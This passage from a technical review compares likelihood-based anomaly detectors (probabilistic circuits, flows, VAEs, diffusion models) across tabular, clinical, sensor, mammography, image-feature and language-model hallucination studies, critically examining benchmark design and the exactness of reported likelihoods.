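No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to include circuits, flows and VAEs together. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) tested two flows and a hybrid of a circuit and a flow alongside autoencoders. *Sum-Product-Transform Networks* (Pevný, Šmídl and colleagues, 2020), which introduced that hybrid, comes closest to a full comparison. The hybrid is a circuit with added nodes that transform the variables invertibly, as a flow does. Marginals and conditionals remain exact if the transformations are affine and the leaves are Gaussian.

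They compared seven detectors on 21 small and medium-sized datasets. The means below are averages of their published figures.

| Detector | Average rank out of 7 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.57 | 0.88 |
| Circuit–flow hybrid | 2.70 | 0.87 |
| Sum-product network | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian mixture | 3.48 | 0.85 |
| VAE | 3.57 | 0.85 |
| Isolation forest | 5.00 | 0.83 |
| Masked autoregressive flow | 5.29 | 0.80 |

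The circuits beat the VAE and the flow on average, but the simple nearest-neighbour method, which scores a record by its distance to the closest training records, was at least as good as either circuit. The flow came last and had overfitted badly. On the MINIBOONE data, its average log-likelihood for new normal records was about −966,000, compared with 162 for the hybrid. Its ranking therefore doesn't show that flows are worse than circuits for tabular data, especially since a different, more reliable flow came first on ADBench.

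The set-up also favoured density models. Pevný and colleagues used only easy anomalies, arguing that harder ones do not lie in low-density regions and so aren't really anomalies. This removed many of the cases in which a likelihood threshold would fail. They also used some labelled anomalies to choose each model's settings, which they admit goes against the usual assumption that none are available.

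Models that fit the normal data better did not always detect outliers better. On another set of satellite measurements, the hybrid had a higher average log-likelihood for normal records than the sum-product network (4.6 versus −9.7) but a lower AUROC (0.86 versus 0.97). The comparison isn't exact, because Pevný and colleagues selected models separately for the two tasks. Neither these outlier tests nor those of the Generative Forests and ABDA used a circuit's ability to score incomplete records exactly.

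### What the averages hide

Although the VAE ranked in the middle in that comparison, it was the best of the seven detectors on seven datasets and the worst on six. The flow's scores on ADBench also varied widely around their mean of 0.8575, with more than a third of the datasets above 0.95 and five below 0.6.

Two benchmarks may use the same dataset name for different tasks. On yeast, the ADBench flow scored below 0.5, while all seven of Pevný and colleagues' detectors scored between 0.67 and 0.82. Pevný and colleagues had built their version of the dataset by a different procedure and kept only the easy anomalies.

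A method's rank also depends on which other methods a study includes. Kim and colleagues left out nearest neighbours. In *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, Bershtman and Cohen (2026) tested that method on the same 47 datasets, training on 70% of the normal records, and got a mean AUROC of 0.851. Five classical detectors that appear in both studies, including isolation forest and the local outlier factor, have mean AUROCs that differ by no more than about 0.012 from one study to the other. Nearest neighbours would therefore probably have come close to the flow in Kim and colleagues' study, and might have matched it.

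Clean training data matter even more. When Bershtman and Cohen left anomalies in the training set at their natural rate, the mean for nearest neighbours fell from 0.851 to 0.739 and the mean for the local outlier factor from 0.829 to 0.654. Isolation forest's mean fell only from 0.796 to 0.764, making it the best of the established methods. Kim and colleagues tested their flow with contaminated training data on three datasets. Raising the number of anomalies from 1% to 5% of the number of normal records lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04. The flow may therefore be fairly robust, but nobody knows whether it would still outperform the other methods across the benchmark.

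Bershtman and Cohen also found an error in ADBench's software. For the twelve datasets with fewer than 1,000 records, it duplicates records before dividing them into training and test sets, so most test records also appear in the training data. A detector that memorises its training records can therefore score misleadingly well on those datasets.

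## Experiments with marginal and conditional scores

The earlier image and tabular experiments used complete inputs, for which circuits compute likelihoods no more exactly than flows do. Marginals and conditionals let a detector score a record with missing values, identify the features that make a record unusual, and detect values that are unusual only in combination. Much of the evidence comes from Gaussian mixtures and Bayesian networks rather than large circuits. But a Gaussian mixture is a small circuit, with one sum node over multivariate Gaussians, and its marginals are also exact.

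### Records with missing values

Most detectors need a value for every feature, so practitioners usually fill in missing values first, which is called imputation. Filling in a feature's average can make a normal record look anomalous. *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Missing Values* (Dietterich and Zemicheal, 2018) gives an example with two strongly correlated features, where the first is missing and the second is −3.2. The first feature's average is −1.20, but hardly any records lie near (−1.20, −3.2), so a detector would flag the filled-in record. The most likely value given the second feature is −2.31, which puts the record in a denser region. Marginalization fills in nothing and scores the record by the density of the second feature alone, which is fairly high at −3.2.

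They compared these approaches using an ensemble of up to 45 Gaussian mixtures, with the average of −log p(x) as the anomaly score. For the more careful kind of imputation, they used MICE, which repeatedly predicts each missing feature from all the others by regression. They tested on benchmarks built from public datasets, after deleting up to 80% of each record's values at random.

Marginalization had the best average AUROC once 40% or more of the values were missing, although Dietterich and Zemicheal had expected it to do worse than MICE. With half the values missing, it was the best method on six of the source datasets and clearly worse on only one. On artificial data, its lead came mainly from a test with three clusters of normal records, where an average can fall in the empty space between clusters. Filling in the average did slightly better in the other three artificial tests.

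Their expectation came from comparing each method with an ideal score, which averages −log p(x) over everything the missing values could be, given the observed ones. If o stands for the observed features and m for the missing ones, the product rule gives

E[−log p(o, m)] = −log p(o) + H(m | o)

where the average is over m and H(m | o) is the entropy of the missing values given the observed ones. The marginal score therefore differs from the ideal one only by this entropy, which describes how uncertain the missing values are and not how strange the observed ones are. Under a single Gaussian, the entropy is the same for every record with the same gaps, so both scores rank those records identically. This may help explain why marginalization did better than expected.

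Random deletion is the easiest case for every method. In practice, a sensor may stop reporting because the machine has overheated, and then the gap is evidence of a fault. Marginalizing over the missing reading discards that evidence. A circuit could use it if it included a binary variable for whether each reading is present.

### One threshold for different numbers of features

Densities over three features and densities over ten need different thresholds. Dietterich and Zemicheal avoided this problem because their test records all had the same or nearly the same number of missing values. They write that, other things being equal, fewer features give a higher density. That is always true of discrete probabilities, but adding a feature can raise or lower a density. Adding an independent Gaussian feature whose value equals its mean multiplies the density by about 0.4 if the standard deviation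 is 1, and by about 4 if it is 0.1.

They suggest using a tail probability instead, the probability that the model generates an input with a density no higher than the record's. Under a standard Gaussian, a value of 2 has a density of 0.054 and a tail probability of 0.046. If a second, independent feature is exactly average, the density of the pair falls to 0.022, but its tail probability rises to 0.135 because the record as a whole is less unusual. A density threshold of 0.03 would flag the pair and accept the single value, while a tail-probability threshold of 0.05 would do the reverse. If the model is right, the tail-probability threshold flags 5% of normal records, whichever features are missing.

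A circuit's upward pass doesn't give the tail probability, because it is neither a marginal nor a conditional. One can estimate it by scoring many held-out normal records on the same features and finding the fraction whose density is at least as low as the test record's. Each new pattern of missing features needs its own estimate. Twenty features have more than a million possible patterns, but a system only has to calibrate for those that occur.

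### What a flow or VAE needs for the same score

Integrating a flow's density numerically with 100 grid points per missing feature takes 100 runs of the network for one missing feature and a million for three.

Sampling plausible values for the missing variables can be computationally hard. *Composing Normalizing Flows for Inverse Problems* (2020) proves this for flows whose coupling layers shift values without scaling them, as in NICE, the flow that ranked first on ADBench. If an efficient algorithm could sample some of the variables given exact values of the others for every flow of this kind, fast randomized algorithms would exist for all NP-complete problems, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The result holds even if the samples can be slightly wrong, but it doesn't apply if the observed values only have to match approximately. The proof concerns the worst case, so a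 particular trained flow may be easier to sample from.

Training data can also have missing values. *Marginalizable Density Models* (2021) introduces MDMA, a density model that can train directly on the values that are present, with slightly less computation than on complete records. The flow in the same experiment needed MICE to fill in the missing values before training. Filling them in from similar records instead of with MICE gave the flow worse results at every rate of missing values.

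A VAE handles missing features more easily than a flow does. Many VAEs treat the features as independent given the hidden code, so a missing feature can be left out of p(x | z). The score is still a bound or an estimate, because the integral over codes remains. The encoder was also trained on complete records, so it needs retraining, or filler values for the gaps, before it can accept a partial record.

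No study seems to have compared how long a circuit and a flow or VAE take to compute anomaly scores for incomplete records. It is clear from how the models work that they need different amounts of computation, but the size of the difference in practice is unknown.

### Explaining an anomaly by adding features

An analyst who receives an alert about a record with 40 features needs to know which ones to check first. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015) presents the features one at a time, most suspicious first, until the analyst is sure. An explanation is better if the analyst needs to see fewer features.

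The main method, sequential marginal, starts with the feature that has the lowest marginal density, then repeatedly adds the feature that gives the lowest joint density with those already chosen. A simpler version needs less computation because it ranks the features by their individual densities and ignores how they interact. The alternative, dropout, starts with all the features and removes the one whose absence makes the record look most normal. It presents that feature first.

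All of these methods need marginals over many subsets of features, which Siddiqui and colleagues computed exactly from an ensemble of Gaussian mixtures. They tested the methods on more than 10,000 benchmarks built from seven datasets with 3 to 11 features each. To simulate the analyst, they trained a random forest on labelled data for every subset of features to estimate the probability that a record was normal. The simulated analyst recognized an anomaly when this probability fell to a chosen level, and they averaged the results over levels of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

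Every method beat a random order. The marginal methods were significantly better than dropout on four of the seven datasets and never significantly worse. On a dataset of about 620,000 network connections with 41 features, the marginal methods needed to reveal only about one feature on average. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that dropout does worse because removing one feature out of many often barely changes the density, so its first choices are unreliable.

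Accounting for interactions between features made almost no difference, probably because a single well-chosen feature was nearly always enough on most of the seven datasets. When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the density model with the simulated analyst's probabilities, the sequential version often did better than the one that needs less computation. Joint marginals may therefore matter more when the model is better, or when the anomaly lies in a combination of values.

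The order of the features also depends on their units. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres could move it to the front of the explanation, even though the length itself is the same.

### Explaining an anomaly by removing features

Lüdtke, Bartelt and Stuckenschmidt (2023), in *Outlier Explanation via Sum-Product Networks*, use a circuit to search in the opposite direction. Earlier search methods fitted a new density model to every subset of features they tried, which takes longer the more subsets there are. A circuit needs training only once, because one upward pass gives the density of any subset. The method, backward elimination, works like this:

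1. Train one sum-product network on all the features.
2. For the record in question, leave out each feature in turn and compute the marginal density of the rest.
3. Remove for good the feature whose absence leaves the lowest density, since the record still looks strange without it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one feature is left. This gives one candidate explanation of each size.
5. Choose between the sizes.

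Step 3 of the printed pseudocode reverses the rule in the paper's text and keeps the highest density. This would discard the most suspicious feature first, so the text is the version to implement.

Adding a third warning light to the earlier machine shows why the direction matters. As before, the first light is on and the second is off, which has probability 0.09. The third light is independent of the others and is in a state that has probability 0.3, so the whole record has probability 0.027. The probability of the remaining two lights is 0.126 without the first light, 0.174 without the second and 0.09 without the third. The last is the lowest, so the method removes the third light and keeps the two that disagree.

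A forward search that keeps only its best candidate gets this record wrong. Individually, the three readings have probabilities 0.58, 0.42 and 0.3, so the search starts with the third light, which is irrelevant. The lowest probability for any pair containing that light is 0.126, and the search never evaluates the pair of readings that disagree. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several candidates at each size, and Lüdtke and colleagues kept ten.

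#### Choosing the size of the explanation

Comparing explanations of different sizes raises the same problem as comparing records with different gaps. One existing solution is a z-score, which takes the record's score on a subset, subtracts the training records' average score on that subset, and divides by the standard deviation of their scores. This requires scoring every training record on every subset.

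Lüdtke and colleagues propose a rule that needs less computation and uses only the record. It compares the lowest log-density found at each subset size and chooses the smallest subset whose value is more than a threshold κ below the value for the previous size. For the three lights, the values are −0.87 for one light, −2.41 for two and −3.61 for three. With κ = 1, the rule chooses two lights, because the first fall is 1.54. With κ = e, or about 2.72, no fall is large enough, so the rule returns the single least likely reading, which is the irrelevant third light.

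In the experiments, the choice between these two thresholds hardly mattered, because the log-density usually fell sharply at the right size. The rule was about as accurate as the z-score with backward elimination and much better with beam search, for example 0.68 against 0.30 on data with 20 features. For continuous data, however, the rule depends on units, since switching from metres to millimetres lowers the log-density by 6.9. The z-score doesn't depend on units, because changing them shifts every record's log-density by the same amount.

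#### Accuracy and running time

The main test used 21 artificial datasets. Each outlier was easy to detect in a particular combination of two to five features and looked normal in any smaller combination. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of reported features that were correct with the share of correct features that were reported. A perfect explanation scores 1. ATON is a neural network, COIN trains classifiers to separate the outlier from nearby normal records, and SiNNE is a beam search that doesn't use a circuit.

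| Number of features | Circuit, backward elimination | Circuit, beam search | ATON | COIN | SiNNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.799 | 0.867 | 0.806 | 0.933 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.646 | 0.668 | 0.589 | 0.667 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.676 | 0.562 | 0.497 | 0.427 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.682 | 0.351 | 0.300 | 0.227 | Not finished |
| 100 | 0.611 | 0.267 | 0.154 | 0.118 | Not finished |

Backward elimination was the only method that still performed well with many features. The design of the data favoured it, because a forward search has no evidence to guide it when an outlier looks normal in every smaller combination of features.

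On nine real datasets, the order reversed. Beam search with the circuit had a mean F1 of 0.641, ahead of ATON at 0.609 and backward elimination at 0.557. These datasets had only ten features each, so a search that keeps ten candidates discards few at the start, whereas backward elimination cannot restore a feature it has wrongly removed. The "correct" explanations are also less certain here, because they were the subsets on which three other outlier detectors gave the highest scores. The test therefore measures agreement with those detectors.

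Backward elimination needs about 5,000 passes through the circuit to explain one record with 100 features. A beam search that stops at five features needs about 4,000, so the more thorough search isn't much slower. On a laptop, both circuit methods took about as long as ATON and much less time than SiNNE, which had not finished after 5,000 seconds on datasets with more than 30 features.

Running the same search with a flow would require integrating out the missing features each time or training a new model for each subset. With 100 features, backward elimination would take thousands of new models for a single record, although some of them could be reused for other records.

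### Values that are unusual only in combination

A threshold on the joint probability tends to flag any record with a rare value, even if nothing is wrong with it. Das and Schneider (2007), in *Detecting Anomalous Records in Categorical Data Sets*, instead compare the probability of a combination with the marginal probabilities of its parts. For two attributes, such a comparison can take the form of a ratio:

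r(a, b) = p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))

The ratio is 1 if the values occur together as often as they would by chance, and close to 0 if they occur together much less often than that. Suppose one in 10,000 customs shipments comes from a certain small country, and a certain port receives a fifth of that country's shipments and a fifth of all shipments. A shipment from that country at that port has a joint probability of 0.00002 and a ratio of 1. Suppose also that a product and a country of origin each account for 10% of shipments, but occur together in only one shipment in 10,000. Their joint probability is higher, at 0.0001, but their ratio is 0.01. The first shipment is more anomalous by joint probability, but the second is more anomalous by the ratio and is more likely to have a false label.

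Das and Schneider found that comparing with marginals detected anomalies better than the usual approach on real and partly artificial data. But the comparison needs accurate marginals. If a value occurs only three times in the training data, most of its combinations with other values won't appear there, and their estimated ratios can be near zero by chance. Exact inference in a circuit doesn't make up for that lack of data.

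### Unusual clinical decisions

In medicine, the question is often whether a decision is unusual for a particular patient, because a rare treatment can be the right one for a rare disease. *Evidence-based Anomaly Detection in Clinical Domains* (Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2007) therefore flags a decision if its probability given the patient's condition is low.

The data covered 2,287 patients with pneumonia, and the decision was whether to treat each one at home or in hospital. Yes-or-no facts such as age over 50, heart failure, a fast pulse or low blood oxygen described each patient's condition. The probabilities came from Bayesian networks, which describe each variable with a table of its probabilities given a few other variables. One version learned which variables to connect. A simpler version, naive Bayes, assumed that the facts about the patient are independent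 once the decision is known.

Three physicians reviewed 100 of the cases, 21 that naive Bayes had flagged and 79 chosen at random. They judged 23 decisions to be anomalous, meaning that at least two physicians disagreed with the decision or all three were unsure. The table shows how well each model's probabilities matched that judgement when the model was trained either on all patients or on the 40 most similar to the one under review.

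| Model | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, 40 most similar |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Learned network | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The similarity measure in the last column gave more weight to facts that predict the decision. Restricting the data this way helped naive Bayes, whose simple assumptions fit a narrow group better. It didn't help the learned network, perhaps because 40 patients are too few to estimate a more complex model.

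At one threshold, the learned network caught 53% of the anomalous decisions, and half of its alerts were correct. The test cases contained more anomalies than a hospital would see, because naive Bayes had selected some of them. Correcting for this, Hauskrecht and colleagues estimate that about a third of alerts would be correct at a threshold that catches 30% of anomalies. The physicians also saw only the facts available to the model, so the study doesn't show how often a full medical record would have justified the decision.

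#### From a joint model to direct prediction

A circuit would have had little advantage in this study. When the patient's data are complete and the decision has two options, any model with an exact joint probability can compute the record's probability with each option and compare the two. A flow can do the same for a continuous feature by evaluating a grid of possible values. A circuit becomes useful when part of the patient's data is missing.

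A joint model isn't necessary if we know in advance which decision to check. The later study *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2013) used support vector machines, a type of classifier, to learn the probability of each decision directly. The data came from 4,486 heart surgery patients. Every morning the system summarized each patient's record in 9,282 features and checked orders for 335 laboratory tests and 407 medications. It raised an alert only if an action looked unusual on two consecutive days.

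Fifteen physicians, in groups of three, reviewed 222 alerts. Most of the group found the alert useful in 121 cases (55%). The share was 66% for alerts about missing laboratory tests, 49% for medications that perhaps should have been stopped, and 40% for missing medications. It rose with the strength of the alert, from 25% for the weakest to 66% for the strongest. These figures don't show how many errors the system missed, because the physicians reviewed only alerts.

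One useful alert concerned a patient whose thyroid medication had run out during an unexpectedly long stay. A false alert recommended heparin, which prevents blood clots, for a patient who was going back to surgery because of bleeding. Exact inference wouldn't have prevented the false alert, because the bleeding was recorded only in free-text notes, which the system did not read.

Direct prediction requires a separate model for each target. Hauskrecht and colleagues trained 1,149 models and kept the 706 that predicted well enough. One joint model could in principle make all of these predictions. It could also detect when a doctor had replaced one drug with another, which the separate models could not. However, it would have to describe thousands of features well.

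### Faulty readings and changed processes

An unusual value may mean that a sensor is broken or that the process itself has changed, and the two call for different responses. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, distinguish them by looking at downstream variables. A change in the process alters the true value and the variables it affects, while a wrong reading leaves them all unchanged. Their method, CALI, needs a graph of which variables cause which.

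Take a pipeline where the pressure X at the pump affects the pressure Y in the middle, which affects the pressure Z at the end. If Y looks wrong, the two explanations have these densities:

wrong reading of Y: p(x) · u(y) · p(z | x)

changed process at Y: p(x) · u(y) · p(z | y)

Here u is a uniform density for the odd value. It is the same in both cases, so the choice depends on whether the pressure at the end fits better with the pump or with the suspicious reading. The density p(z | x) is a conditional with a missing variable, so computing it means integrating over the unknown true value of Y.

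Suppose each pressure equals the one before it plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and the first two readings are x = 0 and y = 8. If the third reading is z = 0.5, then p(z | x) is 0.27 and p(z | y) is about 2 × 10⁻¹³, so the middle gauge is almost certainly wrong. If z = 8.5, then p(z | x) is about 4 × 10⁻⁹ and p(z | y) is 0.35, so the pressure really rose.

In this simple chain, a circuit trained on clean records could supply both conditionals exactly. CALI doesn't use a circuit, and it makes two approximations. It estimates the integral over the true value from random samples, and it searches step by step for a single best explanation of each record, whereas an exact likelihood would sum over all possible explanations. Each variable can have a wrong reading, a changed process, both or neither, so there are 64 explanations with three variables and over a billion with fifteen.

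In a test with three variables and 500 records, CALI's step-by-step search took 48 seconds on average, while checking every explanation took 1,191 seconds. The step-by-step search's results were nearly as good. Both versions used the same fitted model, so the test measures how much the search shortcut worsens the results, not the error from sampling the integral.

On a physical test rig with known causes, CALI found about 90% of the variables responsible for medium-sized disturbances when it had the correct causal graph. It did worse with a graph learned from the data. All methods performed poorly on weaker disturbances in a set of biological measurements.

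Suhr and colleagues also ran CALI on 5,000 New York taxi trips. One measurement error it found was a 12-second trip with a recorded distance of 9.4 miles and almost identical pickup and drop-off points. It classed a $52 fare for a 1.8-mile trip as a changed process, and the trip's other data confirmed that the driver had charged the flat rate for Kennedy airport. These examples were among CALI's most confident classifications, so they don't measure its accuracy.

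If a variable affects nothing else in the data, we can't distinguish a faulty measurement from a real fault in the system. For example, if the pressure at the end of the pipeline looks wrong, there is no later reading to check it against, so we can't tell whether the gauge or the pipeline is at fault, even with unlimited data of the same kind.

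## Experiments on learned features: breast X-rays, photographs and language models

Most of the detectors described so far scored raw values, such as pixels, sensor readings or the columns of a table. Another design first uses an encoder, usually a neural network, to compress an input x into a shorter list of numbers z, called its features. A density model fitted to the features of normal data then computes log p(z). A good encoder drops the local texture that dominates pixel likelihoods, and a few hundred features are easier to model than thousands of pixels.

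The likelihood is then exact for the features, not for the input, so two inputs with the same features get the same score under any density model. Suppose an encoder reduces the machine's two warning lights to the number that are on. The counts 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.33, 0.18 and 0.49, so a record with only one light on is still the least likely. If the encoder instead keeps only the first light, a record with only that light on gets a probability of 0.58, the same as an ordinary record with both on. No density model of that feature can distinguish the two records, because the encoder has discarded the second light. The choice of encoder also determines the coordinates, which affect how densities rank inputs.

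### A circuit on patches of breast tissue

*Anomaly Detection using Generative Models and Sum-Product Networks in Mammography Scans* (Dietrichstein, Major and colleagues, 2022) trained only on healthy breast X-rays, because outlining tumours by hand takes expert time. The researchers took 2,798 images from 695 healthy exams in a public database and cut 120 patches of 64 by 64 pixels from each. They compressed each patch from 4,096 pixels to 64 features with an autoencoder, an encoder trained together with a decoder that rebuilds the input from the features. A random sum-product network then learned the distribution of those features. At test time they scored a patch around every sixteenth pixel to map how unusual the tissue was.

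The test set had 79 scans with masses and 30 with calcifications, which are small deposits of calcium. For each of three autoencoders, the table compares the circuit's likelihood with the autoencoder's own score. For the variational autoencoder, that score is the lower bound. For the other two, it is the reconstruction error, which is the difference between a patch and its rebuilt copy. The figures are AUROCs averaged over scans.

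| Autoencoder | Masses, own score | Masses, circuit | Calcifications, own score | Calcifications, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Variational | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| With discrete features | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

On masses, the circuit's gains were statistically significant for the plain and discrete autoencoders but not for the variational one. Its lead over f-AnoGAN, an established detector for medical images that scored 0.85, was not significant. Although the AUROCs rose, the outlines of the flagged regions barely improved. With the plain autoencoder, the average largest distance between the flagged region and the true one fell only from 30.8 to 30.1 pixels.

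None of the differences on calcifications were significant. Dietrichstein and colleagues attribute the weaker results to dense tissue, which made up 40% of those scans and only 14% of the scans with masses. The method's design may also have contributed. An autoencoder trained to minimise the average error over 4,096 pixels can leave out a few bright specks with little increase in that error. If it does, the patch gets the features of healthy tissue and an ordinary likelihood. The reconstruction error would still include the specks, because they are in the patch but missing from its reconstruction. That would explain why two of the three autoencoders did slightly better without the circuit, but with 30 scans it is only a conjecture.

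The study did not fit a simpler density model to the same 64 features, so the gain on masses may not require a circuit. Because every test scan contained a lesion, the AUROCs measure how well the score locates a lesion within a scan, not how well it identifies patients who have one.

### A diffusion model on the features of a classifier

Järve and colleagues asked whether likelihood fails on images because of the pixels or because of density estimation itself. They took features from ResNet-18 networks trained to classify CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, and trained a diffusion model on the features of each dataset.

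A diffusion model's training objective gives only a lower bound on log p(z). But the trained network also defines a path that carries each feature vector z(0), without any randomness, to a point z(T) that should look like Gaussian noise. Following the path gives the likelihood:

log p(z(0)) = log q(z(T)) + ∫ Tr J(t) dt

Here q is the Gaussian density, J(t) is the matrix of derivatives of the path's velocity at time t, and the integral runs from 0 to T. The integral replaces a flow's log-determinant and adds up how much a small volume stretches or shrinks along the path.

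Computing the whole matrix at every step would be slow, so a program estimates its trace by multiplying it on both sides by random vectors. For a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), the vector (1, 1) gives 7 and the vector (1, −1) gives 3. Their average, 5, is the correct trace. Järve and colleagues also approximate the path in 50 steps. They call the resulting likelihood exact, but note that they mean exact up to a desired accuracy. Their printed formula for the velocity seems to use the noise rate g where it should use g². A program that followed the printed formula would not compute the model's likelihood.

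The table gives AUROCs for near-OOD images, which resemble the training data, and far-OOD images, which do not. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, and the far sets include house numbers and textures. All the scores use the same features.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion log-likelihood | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.762 / 0.794 | 0.522 / 0.638 |
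| Density of the end point z(T) only | 0.894 / 0.925 | 0.759 / 0.781 | 0.591 / 0.711 |
| Diffusion loss | 0.877 / 0.904 | 0.795 / 0.768 | 0.809 / 0.857 |
| Gaussian with independent features | 0.692 / 0.754 | 0.705 / 0.672 | 0.709 / 0.772 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.816 / 0.932 |

On CIFAR-10/SVHN, the log-likelihood reached 0.933, whereas flows trained on pixels score around 0.1 or lower. The reversal disappeared, as expected under the pixel explanation. However, Järve and colleagues did not train a diffusion model on pixels for comparison, and their encoder had learned from class labels, which the pixel models did not use. Nearest neighbours scored 0.927 on this pair with the same features, without estimating a density. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the features.

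Järve and colleagues concluded from the CIFAR results that better density estimators detect OOD images better. This clearly did not hold on ImageNet-200, where a Gaussian that takes under a minute to fit on a laptop processor beat a diffusion model that had trained for about 19 hours on a graphics card. They suspect that the diffusion model was too small for 200 classes. Li and colleagues had found the opposite of the CIFAR trend with their own density model of image features.

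Scoring only the end point, without the volume term, did better in four of the six columns. The diffusion loss was the best diffusion score on ImageNet-200. It compares how well the model predicts added noise when conditioned on each of the ResNet's top five classes, so part of its success may come from the classifier.

### Features from general-purpose networks

Kim and colleagues, whose flow had the highest mean AUROC on 47 tables, also tested it on ten sets of image and text features from ADBench. The networks that produced these features were trained on general collections of photographs or text, not on the datasets in the test. The flow had the highest AUROC on nine of the ten sets when compared with six neural-network detectors.

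| Features from | Flow likelihood | Range of the six other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.953 | 0.842–0.941 |
| MVTecAD (industrial products) | 0.910 | 0.709–0.887 |
| SVHN | 0.584 | 0.525–0.577 |
| AG News (news articles) | 0.759 | 0.582–0.725 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.501 | 0.467–0.540 |

The SVHN figure is consistent with the diffusion model's 0.933 because the tasks differ. ADBench treats one class of a dataset as normal and draws the anomalies from its other classes, so the task is to tell one digit from the others in SVHN and one kind of object from the others in CIFAR-10. Recognising objects in photographs requires features that distinguish a ship from a frog, but seldom features that distinguish a 3 from an 8. All seven detectors did badly on SVHN, which suggests that the features hold little of the information needed to tell digits apart. On IMDb, where negative reviews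 are the anomalies, every detector performed close to chance.

None of the flow's ten AUROCs was below 0.5. Kim and colleagues attribute this to weaker correlation between the features. They estimate that CIFAR-10 and SVHN vary in about 23 and 18 independent directions (their intrinsic dimensions) in the 512-dimensional feature space, compared with 11 and 7 in the 3,072-dimensional pixel space. This could help explain why no AUROC was below 0.5, but it does not explain when detection works, because the two feature sets have similar intrinsic dimensions and very different AUROCs.

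### PCNET: a circuit on the hidden states of a language model

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent but false statements. Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as an Anomaly*, try to detect this from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes the next token (a word or part of a word). In the larger models they tested, the list has 4,096 entries. Their detector, PCNET, uses a small neural network to compress the final layer's hidden state at the last token to 128 features, then evaluates a circuit of about 1,000 nodes on those features. It marks the answer as a hallucination if the value at the circuit's root is low.

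They tested four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the four models.

| Benchmark | Token probabilities | HaloScope | PCNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 0.55–0.56 | 0.63–0.97 | 0.95–0.98 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading, with unanswerable questions) | 0.61–0.62 | 0.82–0.97 | 0.97–0.98 |
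| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.76–0.82 | 0.72–0.95 | 0.91–0.98 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.47–0.53 | 0.53–0.61 | 0.66–0.81 |

The highest reported AUROC, 0.99, comes from a separate test on CoQA with less training data. PCNET had the best average on every benchmark for every model. HaloScope, which looks for signs of hallucination in unlabelled answers, came within 0.02 of it on three benchmarks for the largest model.

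The token-probability baseline flags answers to which the language model itself assigned a low probability. These probabilities are also exact, because language models are autoregressive, but they were close to useless on TruthfulQA. They measure how likely the wording is, and the wording of a popular misconception can be very likely.

Nielsen and colleagues also use PCNET to decide when to intervene during generation. When they intervene, they choose among the most likely next tokens, penalizing those that lead to anomalous hidden states.

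#### Trained on labelled hallucinations

PCNET is not an anomaly detector in the usual sense, because its training data include the anomalies. The standard set-up uses 250 hidden states from factual answers and 250 from hallucinated ones. If C is the value at the circuit's root, training minimises

0.8 × mean[−log C(factual)] + 0.2 × mean[max(0, 5 + log C(hallucinated) − log C(factual))]

The first term raises the scores of factual states, as maximum likelihood does. The second penalises any pair in which the factual state's log-score is not at least 5 higher than the other's. If the factual state scores −10 and the other −12, the difference is 2 and the penalty is 3. The encoder is trained on the same objective, so it can learn features that separate the two groups.

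This makes PCNET partly a classifier. On CoQA it came close to its best AUROC with 100 training examples, only 50 of them factual. Fifty examples give very little information about a distribution over 128 features, but they can be enough to find a direction that separates two groups. The main experiment lacks the obvious comparison, an ordinary classifier trained on the same 500 labelled states. One of its baselines, semantic entropy probes, trains a linear model on hidden states, but to predict how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, not whether an answer is false.

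The experiments also don't test unfamiliar kinds of hallucination, because the training and test examples come from the same benchmark. Some of the wrong answers may also have been easy to recognise. In two published examples from TriviaQA, Henry VIII's second wife is given as "PARIS" and the owner of the carmaker Seat as "Borgia". The name of another queen or carmaker would be harder to detect as wrong, and PCNET's AUROC was lowest on TruthfulQA, where the false answers are common misconceptions.

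#### Why the score is not an exact likelihood

Nielsen and colleagues describe the score as an exact negative log-likelihood, but their leaves are not ordinary probability distributions. Each leaf mixes a Gaussian, a Laplace and a Student-t distribution, then multiplies the logarithm of the result by a learned factor between 0 and 1, which raises the density to that power. A standard Gaussian raised to the power 0.5, for example, integrates to about 2.24. If the leaves don't integrate to 1, the root generally doesn't either, and the paper calls the root's output unnormalized.

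If a fixed circuit has a finite total, dividing by that total would give a proper density without changing the ranking, so the AUROCs remain valid. But the total can be infinite, because raising a heavy-tailed Student-t leaf to a small enough power makes its integral diverge.

When the encoder is trained along with the circuit, it can also raise the log-density just by shrinking the features. If it divides all 128 features by ten and ordinary leaves shrink to match, the log-density rises by about 295 nats, although the features contain the same information. A flow's volume term would cancel this gain, but PCNET has no such term because a compression from 4,096 numbers to 128 isn't invertible. Log C is therefore a poor measure of how common a hidden state is. The mammography and diffusion studies avoid the problem by training the encoder first and then keeping it fixed.

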